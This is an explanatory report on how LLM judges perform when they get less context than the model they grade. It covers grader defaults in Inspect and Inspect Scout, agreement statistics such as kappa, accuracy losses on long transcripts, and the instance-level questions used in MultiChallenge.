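# Giving LLM Judges Less Context Than the Model Under Test

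## What the judge is shown and what the model saw

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of another model. Given some text and a set of criteria, it returns a verdict such as "pass", or a score. Developers and testers rely on judges because their systems write far more than people can read. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, note that annotating a few thousand outputs takes experts substantial effort, while a deployed system can produce that many in seconds.

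The judge often gets less text than the model it grades did. It may get a final answer without the conversation before it, or a transcript without the model's instructions. Whether this matters depends on what was left out and what the evaluator wanted to know.

### An example and some terms

Suppose a company runs a cooking assistant whose system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places ahead of the conversation) forbids recipes with alcohol. A user asks for help with a dinner for six and, a few messages later, mentions that one guest has a peanut allergy. After forty more messages about starters, shopping and oven times, the user asks for a dessert. The model gives a clear recipe for a chocolate tart with a peanut-butter base and a spoonful of rum. An evaluator then asks a judge whether the recipe is complete and meets every requirement the model was given. If the judge sees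 only the recipe, it has no reason to fail it and returns a pass.

The assistant here is the *model under test*, the model or agent whose behaviour the evaluation measures. (An agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools such as a web browser to carry out a task.) The *judge* is a language model that reads a record of that behaviour and gives a verdict or score based on written criteria, called the *rubric*. The *full record* is everything the model under test received and produced: system prompt, conversation, tool calls, tool results and any recorded reasoning. The *judge's view* is the part or rendering of the full record that the evaluator puts in the judge's prompt. *Stripping* means removing, selecting or summarising parts of the full record to make that view.

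In symbols:

verdict = J(s(T), R)

T is the full record, s the stripping step, R the rubric and J the judge. If the judge sees the full record, s(T) = T. In the dinner example, s keeps only the last message.

Another conversation could end in exactly the same recipe, but with no allergy and no company rule about alcohol. The tart would then be fine. But s(T) is the same string in both cases, so the judge gets the same input and can be right about both only by luck. A more capable judge would not help because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, no judge, however capable, can tell two cases apart if they look identical in its input.

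The judge can also receive information that the model under test never had. A *reference answer* is a correct or exemplary answer that the evaluator gives the judge for comparison. An *instance-level question* is a yes-or-no grading question written for one test item and answerable from the model's final response, such as "Is this recipe free of peanuts?" Both belong in R. The peanut question moves the one fact that matters from T, where stripping can remove it, to R.

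Even a full transcript may not show whether the agent succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of an attempt from its outcome, the final state of the environment. A booking agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. A judge can't tell from the transcript unless the agent or the evaluator checked the database and recorded the result. Anthropic also treats partial views as normal, saying that each grader evaluates "some portion of either the transcript or the outcome".

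### What two common tools leave out by default

In many evaluations, the software strips context without the evaluator deciding to. According to Kumar and colleagues, a general-purpose judge typically gets the prompt and the reply, and sometimes a rubric or reference answer. Judges that check summaries, or answers built from retrieved documents, also see the documents. The standard templates have no slot for the system prompt, the policy the model had to follow or the tools it called.

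Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a good place to see this in detail. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also runs its evaluations on Inspect, and has used it to build LLM reviewers that search transcripts for cheating. Inspect's ready-made grader for open-ended answers is a function called `model_graded_qa`. It has an option, `include_history`, which UK AISI's *Model Grading* lists as False by default. With that setting the judge receives the original input of the test item, the final answer, the criterion and the grading instructions. It does not receive:

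- any user message after the original input
- the model's earlier replies
- tool calls and tool results
- a system prompt that the evaluation adds at run time, since that is no part of the item's input

In the dinner example, the judge would see a request for help with a meal for six, followed by a tart, but nothing about the peanuts or the rum. Setting `include_history` to True puts the full chat history into the question field. A developer who wants something in between can supply a function that renders the history differently.

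When a test item begins with a ready-made conversation, the judge may see only part of it. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.solver* documents a shortcut, `input_text`, that returns an item's input as a single string, but if the input is a list of chat messages, it returns only the text of the last one. An evaluator using such items should print one grading prompt and read it before trusting any scores.

Unless the user names a grader model, Inspect has the model under test grade itself. If Inspect cannot parse the grade, it leaves the item unscored. An unparseable grade is one kind of *unclear verdict*, a judge output that is neither pass nor fail. The other kinds are "unknown", a tie, a refusal and a split panel.

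Inspect Scout has a different purpose, which is to analyse transcripts in bulk. UK AISI built it with the developer Meridian Labs on top of Inspect, as described in the institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. The user writes a question, such as whether the assistant refused a request, and Scout gives it to a judge along with each transcript. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* lists the default filter settings, with `exclude_system` set to True and `exclude_reasoning` and `exclude_tool_usage` set to False. The judge therefore sees user messages, replies, reasoning, tool calls and tool output, but not system messages. It could catch the peanuts but could not know that the rum broke a rule.

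The judge loses more context when a transcript exceeds its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* explains that Scout splits such a transcript into segments that fill at most 80% of the window. The judge answers the same question about each segment independently, and Scout merges the answers. If the allergy is in one segment and the tart is in another, no single call to the judge contains both.

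These defaults are sensible for a lot of work. A one-question trivia test has no history to leave out, and a judge may not need a long system prompt to tell whether the model refused something. But readers can't tell from the resulting accuracy figure which setting produced it. By contrast, every multi-turn grader in AgentScope, a framework for building agents, requires the conversation history as an input.

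### Why evaluators strip, and in what forms

Evaluators also strip records deliberately, for four reasons:

- Length: the record may not fit in the judge's context window, and judges miss things in long inputs that do fit.
- Cost: the evaluator pays for every token (a word or piece of a word) the judge reads, on every item and every repeat.
- Bias: some details, such as the name of the model under test, could sway the judge without bearing on quality.
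- Difficulty: a narrow question about a short text is an easier task than a broad question about a long one.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses a running example in which agents attempted 40 hacking challenges ten times each, with a budget of up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Because logs can be this large, the guide suggests filtering by message type, keeping only a window such as the last ten messages, or breaking long transcripts into smaller units. But it also warns that some signals, such as an inconsistency across a conversation, need full context. Dubois and colleagues considered splitting the transcripts for their own refusal detector but decided against it, because a model can refuse at first and comply later.

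Anthropic often prefers to grade what an agent produced rather than the steps it took, for a reason that has little to do with length. Checks on exact steps tend to be brittle because agents find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. This is good advice when the steps don't matter to the evaluation. It fits less well when the evaluation is about conduct along the way, such as whether the agent broke a rule to get its result.

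Stripping takes four main forms. The table applies each to the dinner conversation.

| Form | What the judge gets | Peanut allergy visible? | Alcohol rule visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | The tart recipe | No | No |
| Selected parts | The last ten messages | No | No |
| Redacted parts | The whole conversation, minus the system prompt | Yes | No |
| Summary | A paragraph on the dinner plan, by another model | Only if the summary mentions it | Only if the summary mentions it |

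By default, Inspect shows the judge a selection (the original input and the final answer), and Scout shows it a redaction. With a summary, the judge depends on what another model picked out as important, and that model may write the summary before anyone has decided what the judge should look for.

### Consistent and wrong

*Reliability* is how consistent verdicts are across repeated runs, judges or raters working from the same material. *Validity* is how well verdicts track the property the evaluation is meant to measure. Usage varies, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for instance, counts validity as one component of reliability. This report keeps the terms separate because stripping can raise reliability, by giving the judge a short recipe with little to be inconsistent about, while lowering validity.

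Kumar and colleagues give an example from RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which human annotators marked the errors. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not allow it to determine the cost. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only this answer and asked, in three independent runs, whether it contained an error. The judge found none in any run, so it was perfectly reliable on this item but wrong each time. Without the passages, the answer seemed careful because it declined to guess. Once the same judge had the three passages, it flagged the answer and pointed to a passage that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

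A judge can be consistent but insensitive to meaningful changes, even when it sees the relevant text. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims in two ways. Some edits changed only wording or format, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others changed how far the claim went beyond its evidence, for example from "may improve performance in this basin" to "improves performance in all basins", so the verdict should have changed. Human annotators, not models, decided which direction each edit went. Across seven judges compared at a similar level of consistency, verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed for only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. Rerunning a judge to check its consistency would not reveal this insensitivity.

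The rubric can also be at fault. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) re-examined an experiment on teams of three agents, each of which had started with some wrong or incomplete information. The original judge compared each output with six facts and flagged any statement incompatible with them. When agents could read all of each other's messages, the rate of flagged facts rose from 0.289 to 0.554, which looked like an error spreading through the team. Rodrigues then had three judges from different vendors separate what an agent asserted from what it reported a teammate as saying. The difference in asserted errors was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The agents had mostly been pointing out a teammate's mistake. Human raters have not yet checked these labels, so the size of the correction is provisional, but the flaw in the original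 question is clear without them. Giving the judge more context would not have fixed a rubric that counted quoting an error as making one.

UK AISI warns that Inspect runs its graders with the provider's default settings, which often involve some randomness, so grades for borderline answers can change from run to run. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it.

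### Measuring agreement

LLM judges have been widely used since 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. GPT-4 and human experts were asked to choose the better of two answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. GPT-4 judged better when it saw the complete conversations in one prompt. When the two turns came in separate prompts, it sometimes lost track of an assistant's earlier reply.

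Those percentages are *raw agreement*, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. They are easy to over-interpret because they include agreement by chance. With ties left out, two raters choosing at random would agree half the time. When Zheng and colleagues counted ties, random agreement fell to 33% and the same GPT-4 judge's agreement with humans fell to 66%, compared with 63% between humans.

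Raw agreement misleads most when failures are rare. Take 100 records, of which people fail 10, and a judge that passes everything. Agreement is 90%, and the judge is useless. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own overall pass rate but gave verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. For the judge that passes everything, pₑ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so κ = 0. A judge that also fails 10 records, 5 of them correctly, again has 90% raw agreement, but pₑ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ is about 0.44.

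Evaluators looking for failures usually also want the *miss rate*, the share of real failures that the judge passes, and the *false alarm rate*, the share of sound behaviour that it marks as failure. The judge with a kappa of 0.44 passes 5 of 10 failures and flags 5 of 90 sound records, so its miss rate is 50% and its false alarm rate is about 6%. For a safety test, the miss rate is probably what matters, and neither raw agreement nor kappa shows it.

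*Krippendorff's alpha* is a similar measure that also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement among raters and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. On a rating scale, it can count 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. Dubois and colleagues recommend it, or Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's for several raters), for subjective qualities such as tone or harmfulness.

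*Rank correlation*, most often Spearman's, measures only how closely two raters agree on the order of items. It runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed). A judge that gives every answer two points too many still has a rank correlation of 1 with the human scores. The extra points do no harm when choosing the best of five models, but they are a serious problem when counting how many answers fall below a passing mark.

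All of these statistics compare verdicts with other verdicts. Agreement with a second run of the judge measures reliability. Agreement with people is evidence of validity only to the extent that their labels track the right property. Chen and colleagues found that simple predictors using only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes, so a judge could reach a fair part of its agreement there without weighing what the answers say. People's labels also depend on what they were shown. Raters who see only the tart recipe will pass it, and the judge will agree with them.

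## How judges fail on long transcripts

Before shortening a transcript, an evaluator has to decide whether the judge can handle all of it. If so, cutting for length only risks losing evidence. Otherwise, the evaluator needs to know why the judge fails, because it can fail in three ways that need different fixes.

Suppose the evaluator gives the judge the whole dinner conversation. The record might not fit in the judge's context window, in which case the software rejects it or cuts part of it off. It might fit, but the judge overlooks the message about the peanut allergy. Or the judge might find that message, and be able to quote it, yet still pass the tart because it reasons less well over a long input than over a short one. The logs look different in each case:

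| What goes wrong | What the log shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The record doesn't fit | An error, an empty verdict, or a prompt that ends before the record does | Compare the prompt's token count with the judge's window |
| The judge overlooks the passage | A normal verdict, with an explanation that never mentions the allergy | Ask the judge to quote any message about what the guests can't eat |
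| The judge finds the passage but reasons worse | An explanation that mentions the allergy and passes the tart anyway | Give the judge only the allergy message, the recipe and the question |

The quotation check can miss failures because asking what the guests can't eat shows the judge what to search for. The judge may quote the right message when asked and still have overlooked it while grading. A judge that returns only a verdict leaves no reasoning to inspect, so it is worth asking for a short explanation on at least a sample of items. If the judge still passes the tart when given only the allergy message and the recipe, the problem is the item's difficulty for that judge, not the transcript's length.

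### Records that do not fit

An accuracy figure can hide rejected records, even though a rejection should be the easiest failure to spot. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared four ordinary LLM judges with 14 *decision models*, cheap models that return a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. One test was LongRewardBench, introduced in *LongRM* (2025). Each item has a question, a long context, candidate responses and the correct judgment. Subramanian used 243 items with two candidates each, so guessing would score 50%.

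Two of the decision models, d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1, have windows of 32K tokens. Subramanian counted every item they rejected as wrong. Both scored 0% on the items in the 64K group, and their overall scores of 45.9% and 45.5% were worse than guessing. On the items they answered, they got 73.8% and 70.4% right. The overall score combines how often the judge returned a verdict with how good its verdicts were, and an evaluator would want to know these separately.

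*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also counts failed calls as wrong. Prompts overflowed the context window especially when they combined a long output with a reference answer and a rubric. An evaluator therefore needs to check that the window can hold the rubric, the reference answer and the judge's reply as well as the record. Some of the other failed calls were refusals, mostly on questions about criminal law, and these lower the score in the same way.

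Silent truncation is worse, because the judge returns a normal-looking verdict on an incomplete prompt. The best evidence comes from Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*. They asked 13 judges to predict which of two pieces of code a developer had preferred in code completion, chat, and edits to existing code. They then compared how accurate the six judges with small windows (2,048 to 4,096 tokens) were on prompts that fitted and on prompts that had to be truncated.

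Accuracy was lower on the truncated prompts in 16 of the 18 comparisons, but the size of the gap varied a lot. Atla Selene 1, a 70-billion-parameter model trained for judging, fell from 47.3% to 18.2% on code completion but only from 36.6% to 34.6% on edits. Skywork Critic, another large judge, hardly changed in chat (52.1% to 51.1%). Many of these scores are below 50% because a judge gets no credit if its choice changes when the two answers swap places. One small model, GRM-Gemma-2B, scored higher on the truncated prompts in two settings and reached 100% on truncated completions, though that figure is probably based on a handful of items.

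These gaps don't measure the effect of truncation, though, because the two columns cover different items. Only long prompts need truncating, and they may come from harder coding problems. Isolating the effect would require running the same items truncated and in full, using a judge whose window fits the full version. The effect may also depend on where the prompt is cut. The prompts for code edits put the two candidate answers last, so cutting from the end would remove part of what the judge is supposed to compare, while cutting from the start would remove background.

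Few general-purpose models still have 4K-token context windows. But agent logs can exceed much larger windows, so overflow is still a practical problem for anyone judging agents.

### Passages the judge overlooks

Judges can miss evidence in a transcript even when all of it fits in their context window. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests whether judges can grade the individual steps of agents that use tools. On the longest quarter of the transcripts, accuracy on single steps fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the judge. Accuracy at finding the first wrong step fell further, by 10.8 to 21.7 points. The drops were generally smaller for frontier models than for small open ones.

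Some of the larger drop is to be expected. Finding the first error among forty steps is harder than among ten, even for a fully attentive reader, and long trajectories probably come from harder tasks. But the benchmark's analysis of individual mistakes is also consistent with judges overlooking details. Judges missed factual errors and policy breaches, especially when these were small or buried in long text, as a spoonful of rum would be in a long recipe.

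In the same analysis, judges also made the opposite mistake, marking sound steps as wrong because they over-read a rule or invented a constraint. A long transcript gives a judge more opportunities for this error too, so an evaluator worried about length should check the false alarm rate as well as the miss rate.

Reasoning before the verdict may help, but the benefit doesn't generalise very well. Google's Gemini was an exception in *AgentProcessBench*. It lost a lot of accuracy on long trajectories without its thinking mode but stayed fairly stable with it. When Chen, Dong and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, an open model, on long outputs, thinking lowered its average accuracy from 57.6% to 52.5%, although it helped on some datasets.

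Judges sometimes fail to notice what is missing from an answer. In one of Chen, Dong and colleagues' cases, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens, covering the software's syntax and much general background, but spent only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation, which was the point of the question. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Checking quotations would not catch this failure because there is no passage to quote. The evaluator would have to ask directly whether the answer deals with the orientation problem.

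### Losses from length alone

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that models do worse on long inputs than on short ones even when they can find the right passage. They studied general tasks rather than judging, but their set-up is close to a judge's position, with the evidence early, a lot of other text after it, and the question at the end.

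The researchers took short problems that the models could usually solve, including school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), coding (HumanEval) and a simple task of adding three variables from a list of fifty. They split each problem into evidence and question, and put filler between the two. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure. With the input padded to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, as well as it did on the short versions, but its accuracy at answering them dropped by 24.2%.

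The essays used as filler in that experiment might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with whitespace. The losses shrank but didn't go away. At 30,000 tokens of whitespace, Llama still lost 48% on the addition exercise, and Mistral-7B lost 30% on GSM8K. They then moved the evidence to the end, right next to the question, so that neither model had to retrieve it from across the gap. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

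In the last variant, Du and colleagues masked the filler by changing the attention calculation so that the model couldn't use those tokens. The model could use exactly the same text as in the short version, and only the distance in position between evidence and question differed. At 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's MMLU score fell from 62.8% to 41.7%, and its HumanEval score fell from 57.3% to 7.3%. Du and colleagues connect this to a cause proposed in earlier work, a bias in training where some positions are much more common than others.

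Both of those models are small and old by now. The three larger commercial models in the study did better with whitespace. GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K at 30,000 tokens and nothing on the addition exercise, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. Claude's results are best left aside because the published table gives identical figures for addition and coding, which looks like a copying error. Du and colleagues didn't run the recitation test on the commercial models because these sometimes refused to recite, so the claim about perfect retrieval rests on Llama and Mistral.

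The study shows that a judge's ability to quote a passage doesn't guarantee that it will use the passage properly. It also explains why shortening the transcript can help even when the judge has overlooked nothing. Mistral's GSM8K score at 26,000 tokens rose from 35.5% to 66.7% when it first recited the evidence and then solved the problem from the recitation alone.

### How newer judges hold up

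Subramanian's LongRewardBench results show how much of the problem remains in 2026 models. The table gives accuracy by length for the 216 items short enough for Kev-4B, a 4-billion-parameter decision model. The last column is calculated from the same figures and combines all items longer than the 4K group.

| Judge | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 8K to 64K pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 59 | 59 | 48 | 41 | 9 | 157 |
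| Kev-4B | 78.0% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 44.4% | 57% |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 61.0% | 77.8% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 55.6% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with thinking | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 66.7% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 83.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 80.5% | 88.9% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 84.7% | 84.7% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 77.8% | 81% |

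Kev-4B's score falls from 78% to 44%, but the 44% is four items out of nine at 64K. The margin of error there is around 30 points either way, so the 64K results shouldn't be used to support any argument. The drop between 4K and 8K is better supported, with 59 items at each length, and the score doesn't recover at longer lengths. On the 157 longer items, Kev-4B did little better than guessing.

GPT-5.6 shows no such decline. Its accuracy on the longer items was within about four points of its accuracy at 4K, with or without reasoning. The accuracy of Haiku 5.5, a small general-purpose model, seems steady up to 16K and lower from 32K, but the results from 32K up cover only 50 items. Opus 5.5's accuracy dips and recovers without a clear trend.

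Scores on short tests poorly predicted these results. On JudgeBench, whose items are short, Opus 5.5 scored 94.7% and GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored 93.1%. On all 243 LongRewardBench items, GPT-5.6 was ahead by a wider margin, 82.7% to 71.8%. Jev 1.14 was statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 without reasoning on all five of the study's main comparison benchmarks, but scored 10.5 points lower on the long items. An evaluator who chooses a judge from a leaderboard of short comparisons may therefore choose the wrong one for transcripts.

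Subramanian didn't repeat Du and colleagues' test of whether a model can recite the relevant passage, so Kev-4B's errors could come from overlooking it, from weaker reasoning, or from both. GPT-5.6 seems to have largely avoided both problems up to 64K tokens on this kind of material, which is mostly documents rather than agent logs.

### Longer is not always harder

In LongJudgeBench, a benchmark by Chen, Dong and colleagues, the effect of length depends on the task. The benchmark has 1,944 items, with expert judgments, from six datasets of long writing: two of research reports and one each of scientific surveys, creative writing, step-by-step reasoning and medical reviews. The outputs average about 9,250 tokens, and the judge has to assess the long text itself rather than search it for a fact that bears on a short answer.

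One study sorted each dataset by length, split it into four equal groups, and measured the accuracy of four judges (Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6) in each group. Accuracy generally fell from the shortest group to the longest on the scientific surveys, the step-by-step reasoning and one of the two sets of research reports. On the other set of reports, all four judges did better around the second-shortest group than at either end. Accuracy showed no clear trend on the medical reviews. It did not decline on creative writing, where some judges did better on the longer pieces.

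Length wasn't varied independently in this analysis, so the three declines could partly reflect harder subjects. The survey results also come from only 41 topics. But if length were the main obstacle for these judges, the pattern should be more uniform.

The step-by-step reasoning data points to a different obstacle. Judges had to say whether the final answer in a long piece of reasoning was correct. Their accuracy, averaged over all the models tested, was 54.9% without help and 81.7% with a reference answer, even though the reference made the prompt longer. These judges had mostly lacked knowledge of the right answer, which shortening the reasoning wouldn't have supplied.

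*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) shows that judging against source material can be hard even when the material easily fits in the judge's context window. Its benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, has 2,000 pairs of responses, each with a source text that the responses should stick to. The source texts average about 1,000 tokens and the longest have nearly 10,000, while most of the judges had windows of 128K. Judges had to consider first whether a refusal to answer was justified, then faithfulness to the source, then completeness, then conciseness. A judge was counted as right only if it picked the better response in both presentation orders, so guessing would score 25%.

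The best of the 20 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. That was in early 2025, and today's judges would probably do better. When the source contained the answer, o1 preferred a real answer to a needless refusal 96% of the time. It picked the more faithful response 84.4% of the time in question answering and 59.2% of the time in summarising. When two answers to a question differed only in concision, it picked the more concise one 15.3% of the time, well below chance, which suggests a preference for longer answers. Telling the judges exactly which criterion to apply brought only small gains.

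Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o read the explanations that six of the judges gave for their correct verdicts. Accuracy fell by about 20 points on average once they stopped counting verdicts that were right for the wrong reason. So a judge can return the correct verdict without using the relevant part of the record, and a plain accuracy score won't show this.

The study found that length affected the average accuracy of six of the stronger judges. With source texts over 1,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 64% for the shortest responses to 21% for the longest. Response length mattered more than source length. But the longest responses were concentrated in the conciseness questions, which judges found hardest, so some of the drop is due to the criterion.

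### Which judges still need a shorter record

If the transcript, the rubric, any reference answer and the judge's reply don't all fit in the judge's context window, the evaluator has to cut something or find a judge with a larger window. If they do fit, whether to cut the transcript depends on the judge.

For a small decision model such as Kev-4B, shortening the input looks worthwhile from about 8K tokens. Subramanian recommends retrieving or filtering the relevant passages before giving long inputs to such a model. For Haiku 5.5, the results give no reason to shorten inputs of up to 16K tokens, but some reason for caution from 32K. For GPT-5.6, they give no reason to shorten inputs of up to 64K. The dinner conversation might come to ten thousand tokens, and a judge as strong as GPT-5.6 should get all of it.

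The cheapest judges tend to handle long transcripts worst. At the list prices Subramanian used, reading a 64K transcript once costs about 13 cents with GPT-5.6 and less than one cent with Haiku 5.5. For a few hundred transcripts, paying for the stronger judge is probably simpler than deciding what to cut from each transcript and checking that the cuts are safe, but for millions, the stronger judge may not be affordable.

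These measurements stop at 64K, but many agent transcripts are longer, and some developers still give judges the whole record. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) evaluates agents that operate a computer, in tasks that can take hundreds of steps. For every step, its judge decides which subgoals the agent was pursuing, whether they were feasible at that point, and whether the step made progress. After trying many designs, its developers chose to put the entire trajectory into a single request. What a step achieves depends on the steps before it, so a judge that sees the steps separately would lack some of the information it needs.

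An evaluator with very long records can adapt Du and colleagues' method to test the judge directly. The evaluator starts with short records that people have checked, some of which contain a known failure, and pads copies of them with harmless turns from other transcripts until they are as long as the real ones. The judge then grades both versions. The failures and the correct verdicts are the same in each pair, so if the judge passes more failures in the padded version, the added text is the cause. If the miss rate and the false alarm rate both hold steady, the evaluator doesn't need to shorten the real records because of their length.

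## Asking a question the final answer alone can settle

A person who has read the full record can find the fact that decides the item and put it into an instance-level question or a reference answer. The judge then needs only the model's final response to answer the question or make the comparison. This removes more context than any other form of stripping. For example, a judge that would never have found a peanut allergy among forty messages can still say whether a tart contains peanuts.

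Asking a question that the final answer alone can settle works when the evaluator knows the conversation beforehand, as in a test where every model replies to the same history. It's harder with agents, because each run is different and the fact the judgment depends on may emerge only during the run.

### How MultiChallenge writes its questions

Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, built a benchmark of 273 conversations, each ending with a request from the user. The conversations average five turns and about 1,230 words, and the model under test writes only the next reply. Each one poses one of four challenges:

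- **Instruction retention** (69 conversations). The user sets a rule in the first message that holds throughout. The organiser of a children's film festival rules out films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18, and later asks for historical films.
- **Inference memory** (113). The reply depends on a detail the user gave earlier and doesn't repeat. A user looking for a restaurant mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy, then asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home.
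- **Reliable versioned editing** (41). The user revises something over several turns and then refers back to an earlier version, such as a schedule as it stood before a workshop's end time changed.
- **Self-coherence** (50). The model should stick to what it said before, even if the user implies otherwise. It has explained that an e-reader needs registering after it connects to wifi, and the user then asks whether all that's left is to choose a book.

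Language models draft the conversations. One plans how to make an assistant fail, another plays the user, and a third replies. Human annotators then edit the drafts, and two more layers of reviewers check them. An item is included only if at least three of six frontier models fail it.

In the last step, a human rater writes a yes-or-no question that the judge can answer from the final response alone and that is easy enough for current models. For the nut allergy, the question is "does any of the dessert recipes suggested in this response contain any nuts?" The judge doesn't need to know about the girlfriend or why nuts matter.

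Sirdeshmukh and colleagues write that "yes" means the response has passed, but in this example a "yes" to the nut question means it has failed. Software that counts every "yes" as a pass will therefore invert some of the verdicts, which anyone copying the method can prevent by storing the passing answer next to each question.

Human annotators took an average of 73.6 minutes to produce one item when they started from a machine-written draft, and 154.4 minutes when they started from scratch.

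### What the comparison with raw conversations shows

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues compared two ways of judging the six models' replies. In one, the judge got the whole conversation and general criteria for the type of challenge. In the other, it got only the final response and the question written for that item. The table shows how often each method agreed with human raters.

| Challenge | Whole conversation, general criteria | Final response, written question |
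|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 44% | 92% |
| Inference memory | 38% | 95% |
| Reliable versioned editing | 32% | 95% |
| Self-coherence | 31% | 94% |
| Overall | 37% | 94% |

(The paper's text gives 36% for the first overall figure, without explaining the difference.)

These are raw agreement figures, and human raters passed only about 23% of the replies, so a judge that failed everything would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. The judge with the whole conversation agreed with them only 37% of the time, so it must have passed at least half of the replies they failed. The judge with the written questions was good by most standards, since the published pass rates imply a kappa of about 0.83, a miss rate of about 4% and a false alarm rate of 12% or 13%.

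Sirdeshmukh and colleagues suggest that the judge did so badly with the whole conversation because a model can't be trusted to grade a task it would fail itself. GPT-4o, their main judge, satisfied human raters on only 12.5% of the items. If it overlooks the allergy when writing a dessert recipe, it may well overlook it when grading another model's, and so pass a recipe that makes the same mistake.

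The argument isn't conclusive, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and this judge was told what type of failure to look for. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues also didn't split the verdicts by whether the judge could do the item itself, which would have tested their explanation directly.

Their comparison also changed two things at once. The judge lost the conversation and gained a much better question. Separating the two effects would take two more runs: the whole conversation with the written question, and the final response with the general criteria. I would expect most of the gain to come from the question.<br>

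The conversations are far shorter than those at which judges in the previous section began to lose accuracy, so length was probably not the main obstacle. The result strongly supports writing the question but only weakly supports removing the conversation. Human raters wrote both the questions and the labels, which probably helped the two agree.

Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, has since changed both the judge and the questions. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *MultiChallenge*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro became the judge on 3 February 2026, and 54 items got clearer questions. Those are about a fifth of the original 273 items, all of which had passed two layers of review. Gupta and Siegel (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, explain that some questions were too loose and that some items had several defensible answers. They report that the judge's agreement with people rose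 by more than five percentage points, but they don't give the starting figure. A rise from 94% would put agreement at 99% or higher, which seems too high, so the old judge may have agreed with people less often on newer models' replies.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 53.6% on the benchmark, so it grades many items it would fail. But the original reason for withholding the whole conversation from judges has weakened. In early 2025 every frontier model scored below 50%. The top model on Scale Labs' leaderboard, Muse Spark, now scores 75.5%. A judge that strong would probably do much better than 37% with the raw conversation, but Gupta and Siegel don't report repeating that comparison.

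### Giving the judge a reference answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on shared failures. It changed only the reference answer and left the conversation in the prompt. Six models answered 160 questions written by finance professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and three experts labelled each response correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged the responses with no reference answer, with one the judge had written itself, and with one a person had written.

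The table gives Cohen's kappa with the experts for three of the judges, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Judge-written reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
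| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

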